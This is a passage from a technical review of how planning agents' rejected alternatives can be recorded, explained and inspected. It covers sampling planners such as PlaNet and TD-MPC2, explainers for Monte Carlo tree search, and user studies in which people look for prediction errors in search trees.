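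If the planner stopped here, it would output 1.25, the mean of the kept candidates. None of the six candidates had that value, so the world model never predicted its outcome. A display that highlights the best-scoring candidate would show a plan that the agent didn't carry out. The difference is usually small after several rounds, but it can matter if the kept candidates form two groups, such as one passing left of a post and one passing right, because their mean leads straight into the post.

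PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, works this way on a large scale (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*). It draws 1,000 sequences of 12 actions, keeps the best 100 and repeats for ten rounds. It then carries out the first action of the mean sequence and starts again from scratch at the next step. PlaNet has no policy network, so unlike in AlphaZero, no learned prior favours some actions before the comparison begins. A simpler version that took the best of 1,000 random sequences did worse on all six test tasks.

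To start from better guesses, TD-MPC2, an agent for simulated robots, takes some candidates from a policy network and starts the bell curve at its previous plan, shifted by one step (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023). An alternative may therefore be missing because the agent moved away from it several decisions ago. The planner weights the kept sequences by their scores and samples its action from the fitted curve, so the final choice is again partly random. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) lists the default numbers, including 24 sequences from the policy. An agent that runs this planner only for some decisions has no candidates to show for the rest.

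| Planner | Candidates per round | Kept | Rounds | Steps ahead | Sequences scored per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 12 | 10,000 |
| TD-MPC2 | 512 | 64 | 6 | 3 | about 3,000 |
| Latent-action planner, robot arm | 300 | 10 | 15 | 3 | 4,500 |
| Latent-action planner, navigation | 120 | – | 1 | 8 | 120 |

The last two rows come from *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026). Its agent plans with a model trained on ordinary video and carries out the first action of the best sequence, which is a candidate the model actually scored.

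V-JEPA 2-AC controls a real robot arm by the same method. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes how it encodes a picture of the goal and scores each candidate by the distance between the predicted latent state and the goal's. It samples only actions that move the hand by about 13 centimetres or less, since larger ones were rare in its training data, so swinging the arm straight to the object was never a candidate. *V-JEPA 2* also includes a map of the score for every sideways and forward movement from one position, with the vertical movement held at zero. The map's lowest point lies near the correct action, and the rest shows how much worse the other movements would have been. But the researchers laid out the grid of movements afterwards, so the map shows the scoring function and not the candidates the planner sampled.

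### What the discarded candidates would show

A planner of this kind has an action sequence, the predicted latent states and a score for each discarded candidate. In TD-MPC2 the score is the sum of a few predicted rewards and a value estimate for the final state, and a display could show these terms separately. There are no visit counts, because the planner scores each sequence once. A complete display would also need the round in which the planner drew each candidate, where the candidate came from, and the mean and spread of the bell curve after every round.

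Candidates become more alike as the search goes on, so it matters which round they come from. By the tenth round, PlaNet's 900 discarded sequences may differ only slightly from the final plan, and a list of "the best rejected plans" would mostly contain near-copies of it. The alternatives a person would recognise as different are in the first round or two. A viewer should also compare first actions, because the agent carries out only the first action before it plans again. Two sequences can begin with the same turn and end very differently, in which case a low score for one is not evidence against the turn.

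The planner doesn't use any of this again. Each round passes on only a mean and a spread, and the procedure in *Closing the Train-Test Gap* returns only the last mean. Saving everything would take a lot of storage but is feasible. For one decision, PlaNet predicts 120,000 latent states of about 230 numbers each, or roughly 110 megabytes. Saving the action sequences and the random seed instead would let a tool recompute the rest later with the same model.

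Rendering every candidate as video would be too slow. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, reports that V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds to plan one action with latent states, while planning with generated video takes about 4 minutes under comparable conditions. *DreamAvoid* (2026) describes a robot that imagines short videos while it works to avoid failures at critical moments. Even with a video model compressed for speed, it takes about 2 seconds to generate a 13-frame clip. At that rate, rendering every sequence PlaNet scores for a single decision would take more than five hours. A tool would have to pick a handful of candidates to decode, and its rule for picking them would shape what the viewer sees.

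Some planners from 2026 compare so few futures that a person could read them all. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) tests an agent that operates a desktop computer. A language model proposes three actions, a world model describes in words what each would change on the screen, and another model call scores the results. With three simulations for each action, every decision produces nine written futures, six of them for the two rejected actions. These would be much easier to read than any set of latent states. However, the world model adds little when the agent has a tutorial to follow, so the nine futures may not account for much of its success.

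It's unclear whether this agent saves the futures it rejects. The same is true of DreamAvoid and of *RoboJEPA* (2026), which runs the cross-entropy method with robot world models of up to 8 billion parameters. For RoboJEPA at least, outsiders could add the logging, because its developers are releasing the models and the code that runs the robot.

### How a rendered future can mislead

The decoder that renders a candidate future can introduce mistakes of its own. Dreamer's decoder is trained only on states encoded from real images, but a rendered future consists of predicted states. Guei and colleagues trained their decoder for MuZero on both. DreamerV3's training brings the two kinds of state closer together, but stops penalising the gap once it falls below about 1.44 bits. In Dreamer 4's videos, the items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. If the agent didn't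 mine the iron because of the pickaxe it was holding, the video may show the wrong pickaxe.

A generated video can look realistic and still show the wrong result of an action. Hafner and colleagues compared versions of Dreamer 4 using a score for how closely generated clips resemble real ones overall, and the final design improved it from 306 to 57 (lower is better). That improvement is little evidence that any particular action has the right result. They also compared predicted frames with real recordings, but those recordings contain actions that human players took, whose results the model should predict best.

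World models can also be too optimistic. Hafner and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary footage and kept the clips of players succeeding for the policy, because a world model trained mainly on those clips would have learned to predict success too often. They also withheld the agent's task from the world model. Otherwise, it could have learned to show a diamond whenever the task was to get diamonds, whatever the agent did. Without these precautions, a rendered alternative might look good for reasons unrelated to the action.

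Another problem arises when several futures are possible. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll to position 0 or 10. A model that must give one answer and trains on squared errors does best by predicting 5, where the ball will never be. The resulting picture looks blurred or wrong, so the viewer has at least some warning. With absolute errors, which V-JEPA 2-AC uses, the best answer is whichever position is even slightly likelier. The picture can then be perfectly sharp and show no sign of the other future. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes a version that predicts a distribution instead, but according to *From Generation to Simulation*, its evidence so far consists of theory and toy experiments.

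PlaNet and Dreamer avoid the averaging by sampling part of the latent state at random, and PlaNet didn't learn without this random part. Each film therefore shows only one sampled future. Suppose that the chosen action succeeds 70% of the time and the alternative 50%. If a tool renders one future for each, the chosen action succeeds and the alternative fails in only 35% of cases. In 15% the reverse happens, so the agent seems to have made a mistake, and in the remaining half both succeed or both fail. PlaNet's planner also scores each candidate on a single sampled trajectory. Hafner and colleagues found this sufficient for planning, where thousands of other candidates make up for one unlucky draw. A viewer has only two films to compare, and would learn more from twenty short rollouts per action, or from the share of them that succeed.

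Errors also build up over longer predictions. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives a limit on how much worse a plan can be than the best one, and for models like V-JEPA 2-AC this limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Dreamer 4 has a more abrupt cutoff, because its world model's context covers only the last 9.6 seconds. After that, the model can no longer use anything from the moment of choice to render a future, so if the player turns back to where the two paths divided, it has to make up what is there.

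## Can a search tree be turned into a stated reason for rejecting an alternative?

The displays described so far leave viewers to work out why the agent rejected an action. Several research groups have built programs that try to give the reason in words, with the search tree as evidence. Most of this work concerns *Monte Carlo tree search*, or MCTS, the family of methods that includes AlphaZero's search. In the older form of MCTS, a simulation continues with further actions, usually random ones, instead of ending with a network's value estimate, and the program averages the results.

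### What people ask

In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers imagine a rescue robot whose human supervisor asks why it wants to go left. Suppose the robot reports only that going left gives it an 11% higher chance of clearing the first floor within ten minutes. The supervisor will probably want to know what could happen on each route and which possibilities the robot compared. The search tree contains this information, but it is spread over thousands of nodes, and even the search's designers find such trees hard to debug.

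Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, turned the likely questions into commands for two board games, Connect Four and Breakthrough:

- "Why this move?" compares the chosen move with all the others.
- "Why not that move?" compares it with one alternative that the user names.
- "What if the game goes this way?" lets the user follow any branch down to where the search stopped, and ask the other questions there.
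- "What if you thought more about that move?" starts an additional search.

The program answers the first two by picking a few important positions from the tree and summarising the branches below them. The summary counts how often the simulations reached situations that players recognise as good or bad. In Breakthrough, for example, it lists how often each piece got captured after the chosen move and after the alternative, so a player can see what might be wrong with a move.

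These frequencies need a fair number of simulations. A branch with two visits, like move C in the earlier four-move example, can only give 0%, 50% or 100%. AlphaZero's simulations also stop at the first new position, so they contain fewer captures and wins to count than games played out to the end.

The program uses confidence intervals to choose between phrases such as "probably worse" and "definitely worse", but the wording can be too strong. For KataGo's long search of an empty board, the program would have called one of two equivalent, mirror-image moves "definitely worse" than the other.

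### Checking a formula against the tree

An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, built an explainer for dispatchers who assign passengers to shared vehicles. Each action in the tree gives a passenger to one vehicle, and the states below it contain simulated future requests. The dispatcher fills in a question such as "Why wasn't the passenger assigned to [another vehicle]?", and the program translates it into *computation tree logic*, a notation for statements about branching futures. In this notation, A means "on every branch" and E "on at least one", while G means "in all later states" and F "in some later state". The formula

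AG(passengers on board ≤ seats)

is true if the vehicle is never overfull in any state below the assignment. The program checks every node, flags those that break the formula and records by how much. A template then turns the results into sentences. In one sample answer, the search has simulated about 150 futures, and the passenger arrives late in about 10% of cases. The delay averages 23 minutes and ranges from 19 to 27, because the vehicle makes about four other stops first.

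The numbers in such an answer come from counting, so the wording can't introduce new ones. But the choice of formula matters. An and colleagues translate the question of whether the passenger will arrive too late into two formulas. One is true if the passenger is late in every state, and the other is true if the passenger is on time in every state. If the passenger is late in 10% of cases, both are false, so a plain yes or no would depend on which formula the program used.

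A formula that begins with AG also covers only the states that the search added to the tree. If the search never opened a branch, the tree has no states from that branch that could violate the formula, so the formula counts as true there. "No capacity problem found" is then no more informative than the placeholder value of an unvisited move.

For "why not" questions, the program first checks two hard constraints: the number of seats and the longest time a passenger may spend on board. A vehicle that breaks either one is infeasible, which is a complete reason for rejecting it. Otherwise the program compares scores. In the sample answer, the recommended vehicle scores 192 and the alternative 35, and the program lists more completed trips and better punctuality as the reasons. Both are part of the reward that the search maximises, so they can explain the difference.

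The explainer can also check whether a route has a "reasonable" number of stops. A statement that the green vehicle makes too many stops could therefore be true of the tree even though the stops do not directly lower the vehicle's reward.

One of the sample answers seems to have this problem. It reports that an alternative vehicle, which still wasn't the best choice after further search, would get the passenger there about 33 minutes early in 84% of the new scenarios. But the reward formula subtracts the actual drop-off time from the requested one, and the weight on this term must be positive to discourage lateness, so an early arrival raises the score. A dispatcher may have good reason to avoid such an early arrival, but it can't be why the search scored the vehicle lower. The 82 participants in a survey preferred the explainer's answers to a map or a drawing of the tree, but a reader would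 need the reward formula to notice this problem.

*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets users type any question. A language model sorts questions about a particular decision into 26 types and writes a formula for each. Ordinary code evaluates the formula on the tree, and a language model puts the result into words. The evidence can be a number from one node, an average over several nodes or a comparison of two branches.

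The researchers tested the system on 620 questions with FactCC, an automatic measure of factual consistency. With one attempt per question, the language model Llama 3.1 scored 26% by itself and 68% as part of the system, and the best version of the system scored 72%. Even the best version failed on more than a quarter of the questions, although code had calculated the evidence. Some failures may be FactCC's own errors, and others may come from misunderstood questions, such as when the code calculates correctly but for the wrong vehicle.

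*LogiEx* (2026) extends the approach and adds "Human-Guided Search". A user can ask what would happen under some condition, such as heavier traffic, and the system runs a new search for that case.

### A language model that reads the tree itself

In the logic-based systems, experts have to define the variables, formulas and scoring functions for each new task. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, remove the formulas and let a language model work from the recorded tree. The system handles a question in five steps:

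1. It saves the tree from each decision, with visit counts, values, available actions and the outcomes of each action.
2. The language model, Llama 3.3, extracts the type of question and the state, action or path it concerns.
3. A set of rules, with a person involved, decides whether the tree contains enough evidence.
4. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant node.
5. The language model writes an answer from the question and the statistics.

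Lu and colleagues tested this on FrozenLake, which gymcts also uses. The environment is a small grid with holes, and in their version the agent often slips sideways. They wrote 21 questions, paired each with a saved tree, and labelled the correct interpretation of each question by hand. Some questions concern one decision, some a sequence of moves and some the search in general.

| Step | What the researchers checked | Correct |
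|---|---|---|
| Understanding the question | Type of question | 18 of 21 (85.7%) |
| | State | 20 of 21 (95.2%) |
| | Action | 15 of 21 (71.4%) |
| | Path | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Checking the evidence | Whether the tree can answer the question | 21 of 21 (100%) |
| Writing the answer | Mentions the agent's decision | 16 of 21 (76.2%) |
| | Mentions risk | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| | Mentions the state and action asked about | 19 of 19 (100%) |
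| | Passes all three checks | 15 of 21 (71.4%) |

The figures for the written answers come from the paper's results table. The paper's text instead gives 15 of 21 for the agent's decision and 16 of 18 for the action asked about. The table and the text both give 19 of 21 for risk.

Picking the action is the weakest part of the first step, and it matters most for a question about a rejected alternative. The action also determines where the extra simulations start, so if the model picks the wrong one, the system may search the wrong branch. Lu and colleagues didn't test the extra simulations separately. The perfect score for checking the evidence measures the rules, not the language model.

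The checks on the written answers test whether the required items are present, not whether the reasoning is right. Lu and colleagues call them an initial check and haven't yet run a user study. The results cover only 21 questions in one small environment, so they show that the approach can work, but not how often it would work elsewhere.

### One answer, compared with its own numbers

Lu and colleagues print one complete answer, which explains why the agent chose Left in state 6. It begins with Left having the highest average value, −0.733 over 363 visits. It then gives "high Risk Rates" and lower averages as the reasons the agent rejected Down and Right, and ends with a list of the data.

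| Action | Average value | Risk rate in the argument | Risk rate in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (chosen) | −0.733 | not given | 58.4% |
| Down | −0.789 | 34.1% | 78.4% |
| Right | −0.761 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Of the two rates for Down, 78.4% makes it riskier than Left, while 34.1% makes it much safer, which would be a reason to choose it. Risk is also a weak reason for rejecting Right, because its rate is only 1.6 percentage points above Left's. The answer labels all three actions "High Risk" but still concludes that the agent chose Left partly to avoid risk.

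Lu and colleagues never define the risk rate, but if it counts falls, the usual FrozenLake map suggests that the 34.1% rate for going down is too low. On that map, state 6 has holes to its left and right. The agent moves in the intended direction a third of the time and slips to one side or the other the rest of the time. It therefore falls into a hole two times in three if it tries to go down, but only one time in three if it tries to go left, straight towards a hole. That would have been a useful explanation of a strange-looking move, and the saved tree records the outcomes it depends on.

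Even with the correct number, risk may not be a separate reason. If the search chooses by value, a fall counts against an action only by lowering its average. The answer also omits Up, the fourth action, and gives no visit counts for Down and Right, so a reader can't tell how thoroughly the search examined those two. Lu and colleagues criticise the answer for its length and the missing action, but not for the contradiction.

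The answer names the chosen action, the state and the risk, as the keyword checks require. A stricter check could compare every number in an answer with the tree before the user sees it, which would have caught at least one of the two rates for Down. Checking a stated reason is harder, because the program would need a record of which quantities the search used to choose, and would have to allow only those as reasons.

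### Searching again after the question

Users will often ask about an action that the search neglected, and the tree contains little information about it. All of these research groups therefore let the system search further on request. Baier and Kaisers point out that MCTS can ignore an action for a long time just because another was "luckier" in its first few simulations. In Lu and colleagues' system, the extra simulations are meant to prevent explanations based on incomplete evidence. But the agent used that incomplete evidence to choose, so an explanation of its choice has to include how little it had searched the alternative.

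Suppose a user asks about D, the excellent move that the 100-simulation search never opened. The system runs 50 simulations on D and finds a value of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for A. The user learns that D is the better move, but the reason the agent passed it over is still that its prior was 1% and no simulation tried it.

The opposite result is more likely to mislead. If the extra simulations gave D a value of 0.20, the system might report that the agent rejected D because it leads to bad positions. This explanation would sound convincing because it agrees with the agent's choice. Yet the search had no value for D when the agent chose, and the agent would have rejected D even if D had been winning.

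Baier and Kaisers still make a good case for the extra search. In their example, a chess student asks why the program suggests a timid move when the student could capture the queen. The capture leads to a bad exchange, and the program's chess knowledge steers the search away from it, so the tree contains no refutation. A new search can show the student what goes wrong. Like rollouts made on request for Dreamer, this new search supports only a guess about how training produced the low prior.

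The student may want to know whether the capture is bad or how the program came to ignore it. These two questions fit a distinction that Baier and Kaisers cite from Pat Langley, a researcher on explainable agents. A *preference account* explains why one option ranks above another, however the program found them, and a *process account* explains the decisions made during the search. Extra simulations can improve the preference account, but the process account has to come from the record of the original search.

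Baier and Kaisers also warn about hindsight. Even if the new search proves the user right, the original search may have used its limited time sensibly. One example can't show whether it was sensible to skip a move with a prior of 1%, because that depends on how often such moves turn out to be best.

The timing of the question also matters. Baier and Kaisers distinguish explanations given after the search from collaborative ones, where the user's question can change the decision. If an agent searches D at the user's request and then plays it, the extra simulations are part of its deliberation. An and colleagues' explainer runs before the vehicle sets off, but in their printed procedure the program answers the questions and then applies the original assignment regardless of the answers. In either case, a tool should save the original tree before adding simulations, or the visit counts will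 no longer reflect the search that produced the choice.

Baier and Kaisers leave open the problem of explaining why a search didn't explore a branch more deeply. In a search like AlphaZero's, the selection rule partly explains this. After 100 simulations in the four-move example, the leading score was about 0.57, and D's bonus was its prior times 10. D would have needed a prior of nearly 6% to get a single simulation, but the network gave it only 1%. This is a contrastive reason for the search's behaviour, and it requires no value for D, but it doesn't explain why the network gave D such a low prior.

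### An accurate answer for each kind of rejection

Baier and Kaisers suggest a model answer that begins "I thought a lot about possible consequences of action X". In the rest of the answer, the program states that it spent less time on Y, which seemed less promising, and is less certain about it. This is better than a comparison of values alone because it shows the user how much evidence there is. But "less promising" could mean a low prior or bad results, and the user needs to know which.

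The right wording depends on how the action lost out. The answers below use the numbers from the earlier examples.

| What happened | Accurate answer |
|---|---|
| The action was never a candidate | "The agent drew 20 candidate actions at random, and D wasn't among them. The search has no value for D." |
| The search never opened it | "The network gave D a prior of 1%, too low for any of the 100 simulations to try it. The search has no value for D." |
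| The search barely examined it | "C averaged 0.20 over two simulations, against 0.50 for A. It got so few partly because its prior was 9%, against 60% for A." |
| The search examined it and rated it lower | "B averaged 0.40 over 17 simulations, and A averaged 0.50 over 81." |
| It lost a round of sequential halving | "After two simulations per move, B scored 19.6 for prior and value combined. The two moves that stayed in scored 42.2 and 25.5." |
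| Alpha–beta search cut it | "Black has a reply that holds B to 0.40 or less, and A guarantees 0.50, if the program's estimates are right. B's exact value is unknown." |
| The agent didn't search | "The policy gave this action a probability of 10%. The agent predicted no outcomes before it acted." |

A program could fill in all of these from a template if it had saved the candidate list, the original priors and the scores from each round. If the search examined the alternative properly, the answer should also include the reply or event that lowered the alternative's value. The result of any later search should go in a separate sentence, such as "After your question, a further 50 simulations gave D a value of 0.90, so the agent probably chose the wrong move."

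## Do people find an agent's errors with these displays?

A correct explanation of a rejected action may still help readers little. One way to test a display is to ask people to use it to find mistakes in the agent's predictions. Most of the evidence from such tests of search trees comes from one group at Oregon State University. The group built a planning agent for a game it designed, then had developers, students and game players look for errors in the agent's trees.

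### A game with readable states

The game, Tug of War, runs inside StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game about building armies. Each side has one base in a top lane and one in a bottom lane. Every 30 seconds, each side picks a lane and buys buildings for it, and each building produces one soldier per round. The soldiers march and fight on their own. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. A side wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the side with the weakest base loses.

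*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that resembles AlphaZero but has to learn its world model. People can read the agent's states without a decoder, because each state is a list of quantities that any player would recognise, such as the health of each base, the buildings on each side, and the number of soldiers of each type in each quarter of a lane.

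The agent may have tens of thousands of possible purchases. A network ranks them and keeps the best 20, and does the same for the enemy's, keeping 10. The world model predicts the state after each of the 200 combinations. From each of these states, the search goes one round further with five purchases for the agent and three for the enemy, which gives 3,000 predicted states one minute into the future. A network then estimates the probability of winning from each.

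The agent chooses among the purchases by *minimax*. It assumes that the enemy will make the reply that is worst for the agent, and picks the purchase with the best worst case. If purchase A wins with probability 0.9 against one reply and 0.6 against another, while B wins with probability 0.7 against both, the agent buys B. It rejects A because of a single predicted reply. Minimax doesn't average estimates as MuZero does, so one wrong estimate can decide the purchase, and people have more reason to look for errors in single states.

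The search does not expand purchases ranked outside the top 20. The same network ranks the purchases and evaluates the final states, so a purchase it underrates may never enter the tree, and nobody can find that mistake by reading it.

The interface opens with a replay of the game. At any decision, the user can see a graph of all 20 candidates' win probabilities, sorted from best to worst, and can then open the tree. At first, the tree contains only the principal variation, with the predicted purchases of both sides and the states they lead to. The user can add the next-best purchase at any point, follow it to the end of the search, and drag branches next to each other to compare them.

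Each branch also has a win probability, broken down by how the game would end. In one published example, the agent's chosen purchase has an 88.8% chance of winning by destroying the enemy's top base, and the fourth-best purchase has an 84.0% chance of a good result. A user can see how close the alternatives were and whether they would win in the same way.

### Four hours with 13 lost games

The first people to try the interface were three of its main programmers and two designers of the agent. They spent about four hours together on 13 games that the agent had lost, since errors had probably contributed to those losses. Early decisions were of little use because every purchase had about the same win probability. Decisions just before a sudden drop in the win probability were more useful, as were those where the candidates' probabilities differed visibly.

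Lam and colleagues describe several errors:

- A nearly destroyed base regains health by the next round, although damage in this game is permanent.
- Neither side buys anything in the bottom lane in two branches, but the predicted number of marines there differs between them.
- The enemy has two immortals on the field and no building that could have produced them.
- The agent's base is destroyed in one predicted state, but the search continues for another round and finds a chance of winning there.
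- Two almost identical lines of play end in victory at different bases.

The fourth error resembles MuZero's nodes beyond terminal states, but a reader can recognise it without a decoder. Readers can see the second and fifth errors only when two branches are side by side, so a display of the chosen line alone would have hidden them.

Lam and colleagues argue that if the search procedure is correct, bad play must come from an inaccurate network, so users can check one prediction at a time instead of following the whole calculation, even if the agent plays better than any human. This argument doesn't fully hold in Tug of War, because both sides buy at the same moment, while minimax assumes that the enemy can respond to the agent's purchase. Even with perfect networks, the agent could be too cautious, or too predictable in a game with a rock-paper-scissors element, even though no single prediction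 in the tree was wrong.

The team also wrote a script that searched all the trees from six lost games for predicted rises in base health. In four of the games, it found the error shortly before the loss. Some of the predicted rises were larger than 10%, which could easily change a decision in a close game.

These results show that people can find real errors in such a tree, but not how many errors the team missed or whether it would have found the same ones without the tree. The five people also knew how the agent worked internally, which must have helped them recognise a suspicious prediction.

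### Checking every branch with a rule

Once a person has noticed one kind of error, a program can search for others like it in branches nobody has opened. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) stored the agent's trees in a database and let users write *query rules*, which describe something that should never or rarely happen in a tree. The interface counts the violations at each decision and highlights them in the tree.

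A rule can apply to a single state, such as one with immortals but no immortal building, or to the change from one state to the next. It can also test a symmetry, in which case the program swaps the two lanes or the two players, reruns the networks, and checks whether the predictions swap too. The swapped states weren't in the agent's original search, so a violation shows a weakness in the networks that may have had no effect on the decision.

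The developers tried several rules on one lost game with 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions:

| Impossible event | Violations |
|---|---|
| The enemy's top base gains health | 26,540 |
| The agent's top base gains health | 2,403 |
| A base is damaged although the other side has no buildings | 6,311 |
| Immortals appear without a building to produce them | 663 |
| Banelings appear without a building to produce them | 2 |

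The first rule fails in about a quarter of all transitions and at almost every decision in the game, yet the agent wins 80% to 90% of its games against other agents. Many of these errors are probably too small to change a purchase, or affect all the purchases similarly. In a published picture of the interface, one highlighted error is a rise from 1,991 to 1,994 health points, out of a possible 2,000. The developers excluded trivial rises from the count of 26,540, but the count doesn't separate the errors that changed the agent's choice from the rest. They could have tested this by correcting the health in the predicted states, evaluating those states again and checking whether a different purchase scored highest.

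The large number of violations also makes the result from the six lost games less informative. If the agent predicts impossible rises in health throughout a game, finding such a prediction shortly before a loss is weak evidence that the error caused the loss.

The uneven counts for immortals and banelings are more helpful. Banelings are cheaper and the agent buys them more often, so the developers suspect it had too little experience with immortals to learn which building produces them. They could train the agent on more situations with immortals. This fits He and colleagues' finding that MuZero's model is less accurate for actions the agent rarely takes.

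Lam and colleagues then asked seven graduate students to write rules. All had taken a course on reinforcement learning, but none knew the game or the agent. After a 30-minute tutorial, they spent the rest of a two-hour session writing 126 rules. The researchers judged 98 of them sound, meaning they follow from the rules of the game. Another 12 describe things that would usually be suspicious, and 16 are wrong, so breaking one of those wouldn't indicate an error by the agent.

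About two thirds of the 110 usable rules were new ideas rather than adaptations of examples the students had seen. But one student wrote 41 of the 110 and often repeated a rule with a different lane or player, so the number of distinct ideas is smaller. The researchers scored the rules, not how many of the agent's errors each student found with them, so a sound rule that the agent never breaks counts as much as one that exposes a serious fault.

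Rules have two limits. They can't check a purchase that the ranking network excluded, because the tree has no predicted state for it. They also need named quantities, such as "health of the top base", so they can't be applied directly to an agent like MuZero. Someone could check Guei and colleagues' decoded boards against a rule, such as that a stone in Gomoku never disappears, but a violation might come from the decoder rather than the agent's prediction.

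### The same agent with and without its tree

To find out what a search tree adds, researchers need to compare people who see it with people who don't. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to this. Its participants were 22 students who knew strategy games but had taken no classes in AI, and all watched the same agent play the same game. Half could explore the search tree. The other half saw only its first level, with the present state, the candidate purchases and a value for each. Only this second kind of display is possible for an agent with no world model.

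The agent won this game. At each of seven decisions, the students predicted what it would buy, watched what it did, had two minutes with the display, and then answered questions. The researchers picked out the answers that clearly drew on the display and sorted them into types. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, a summary of the group's studies by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, also gives the number of students who made at least one such statement.

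| | Full tree (11 students) | First level only (11 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Students who used the display in an answer | 10 | 5 |
| Observations about the display | 23 | 7 |
| Inferences about the agent | 16 | 9 |
| Reports of a problem | 9 | 4 |
| Mental demand (median) | 11 | 14.5 |
| Effort (median) | 13 | 15.5 |
| Frustration (median) | 9 | 3 |

The students with the tree made 48 statements that drew on the display, and the others made 20. These totals probably count some answers twice, since the researchers report that only 50 answers passed their filter. The totals also measure how much the students used the display, not whether they were right. The category for problems includes complaints that the display was confusing.

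The content of the problem reports is more informative. In all four reports from the group without the tree, students questioned the agent's strategy, for example by asking why it had left money unspent. Some students with the tree showed that a particular prediction was false. One noticed that the agent had predicted marines when the enemy had produced only two immortals, and another noticed that it had prepared for an attack in the bottom lane when the attack came in the top lane.

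The other group couldn't have done this because its display had no predicted states to check. The comparison shows that people will use such predictions when they have them, but not that the tree made them better at a task both groups could have done.

These corrections also concern the line of play that the agent followed. The students had already watched the next round, so they could compare it with the prediction. They couldn't do this for a rejected purchase, because nobody saw what would have happened after it. At first, the display seems to have shown the full future of only the best purchase. Dodge and colleagues quote three students from this group who corrected a prediction, and two of them never opened the future of any other purchase. A display of the principal variation might have been enough for those two.

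In both groups, about half of the students only moved around the display or zoomed in on it. Of the 21 with usable screen recordings, ten never added or moved a branch. Five students with the tree opened the futures of rejected purchases, 50 times in total, and most often opened the future of the second-best purchase. Many users will therefore not see what a tool leaves out of its opening view, even if one click would show it.

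The students with the tree reported less mental demand and effort but more frustration. Only 15 of the 22 answered these questions, so one or two people could have moved a median noticeably, and Dodge and colleagues consider the groups too small for statistical comparison. The ratings also cover the whole session, including the questions and the waiting. The smaller display may have made students work harder by leaving them to guess what lay behind the values, but the data can't confirm this.

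Several students wanted to ask about a kind of purchase instead of a particular one. They wanted to know why the agent hadn't spent all its money. Dozens of different purchases might have used it up, and the five best candidates may include none of them. Dodge and colleagues suggest letting users select every action of a given kind and compare the chosen purchase with all of them.

An earlier study in the same paper shows that people can also read too much into a tree. Dodge and colleagues gave 11 students a paper version of the tree showing the agent's four best purchases. One student was certain that the agent was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base, and others also described long-term plans. But the search covered only two rounds, and the diagram contained no such plans.

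### The same tree with and without a procedure

The students had to understand the agent and also work out how to inspect it. The researchers wanted to give people a method for inspecting the agent, so they adapted the *after-action review*, a debriefing method that the US Army developed in the 1970s, and called their version AAR/AI. A facilitator first explains the rules and the agent's goal. For each decision, the person then says what should happen, what did happen, why it happened and what the agent should change. At the end, the person reflects on the whole session.

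Both groups in the comparison of trees had used this procedure, so that study couldn't show whether it helped. In *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna, Dodge and colleagues tested it with 65 people who had played strategy games but had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. They randomly assigned 33 people to the procedure and 32 to a simpler set of questions. Everyone knew that the agent would lose and had to look for problems in its predictions.

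Both groups saw the same tree at two decisions, each with five known errors. The tree was a trimmed version of the agent's search, showing five of the 20 candidates: the best two, one from the middle and the worst two. The errors had occurred naturally, but people in trial runs had rarely noticed the subtle ones, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten.

In one error, the tree shows three very similar purchases by the agent in a predicted state. It predicts a near-certain win after two of them but a 0.1% chance of winning after the third, which differs by a single marine building. Nothing in the game could explain such a drop. Going by the researchers' descriptions, three of the ten errors stand out because neighbouring branches have inconsistent predictions like these. Most of the others are impossible even without comparing branches, such as a base that regains health.

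Participants earned one point for locating an error and another for describing it. *Recall* is the share of the 20 available points that a participant earned, and *precision* is the share of what they reported that was correct.

| | With the procedure (33 people) | Without it (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

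All three differences are statistically significant, though the one in precision only narrowly. For each of the ten errors, more people found it with the procedure than without it. Khanna and colleagues say that people with the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any particular error, but their figure of 5.9 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If people had an 8% chance of finding an error without the procedure, an odds ratio of 5.9 would give them about a 34% chance with it, which is roughly four times as likely. Average recall, which includes partial credit, was about three times as high with the procedure.

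People who had the tree but not the procedure earned an average of only 1.6 points out of 20, even though they could spend up to 40 minutes on each decision and the researchers had made most of the errors easier to see. The procedure helped a great deal, but people who had it still missed more than three quarters of the points.

The researchers had exaggerated every error except one, a single marine missing from one of three neighbouring branches. Nobody without the procedure found it. It was probably the hardest of the ten to find, since it was small and could only be noticed by comparing branches. A query rule would catch this kind of error immediately.

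The low precision may slightly understate the participants' accuracy. The researchers gave credit only for the ten known errors, but the agent's trees contain many others, as the query rules later showed. Some of the reports that received no credit may have described real mistakes.

It's unclear which part of the procedure caused the improvement. People who used it had to say why each problem had occurred and what they would change. They also had to finish one row of the tree before moving to another, and they could label the problems they found. They spent significantly more time on the task, so some of the improvement may come from looking longer. Those who labelled problems with concepts from the game, from arithmetic or from AI tended to score higher, but this may be because people who understood the tree better also thought of better labels.

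The two groups didn't differ significantly in the mental demand or effort they reported, even though one group's inspection was longer and more careful. About a fifth of the participants skipped those questions.

### One laboratory and one game

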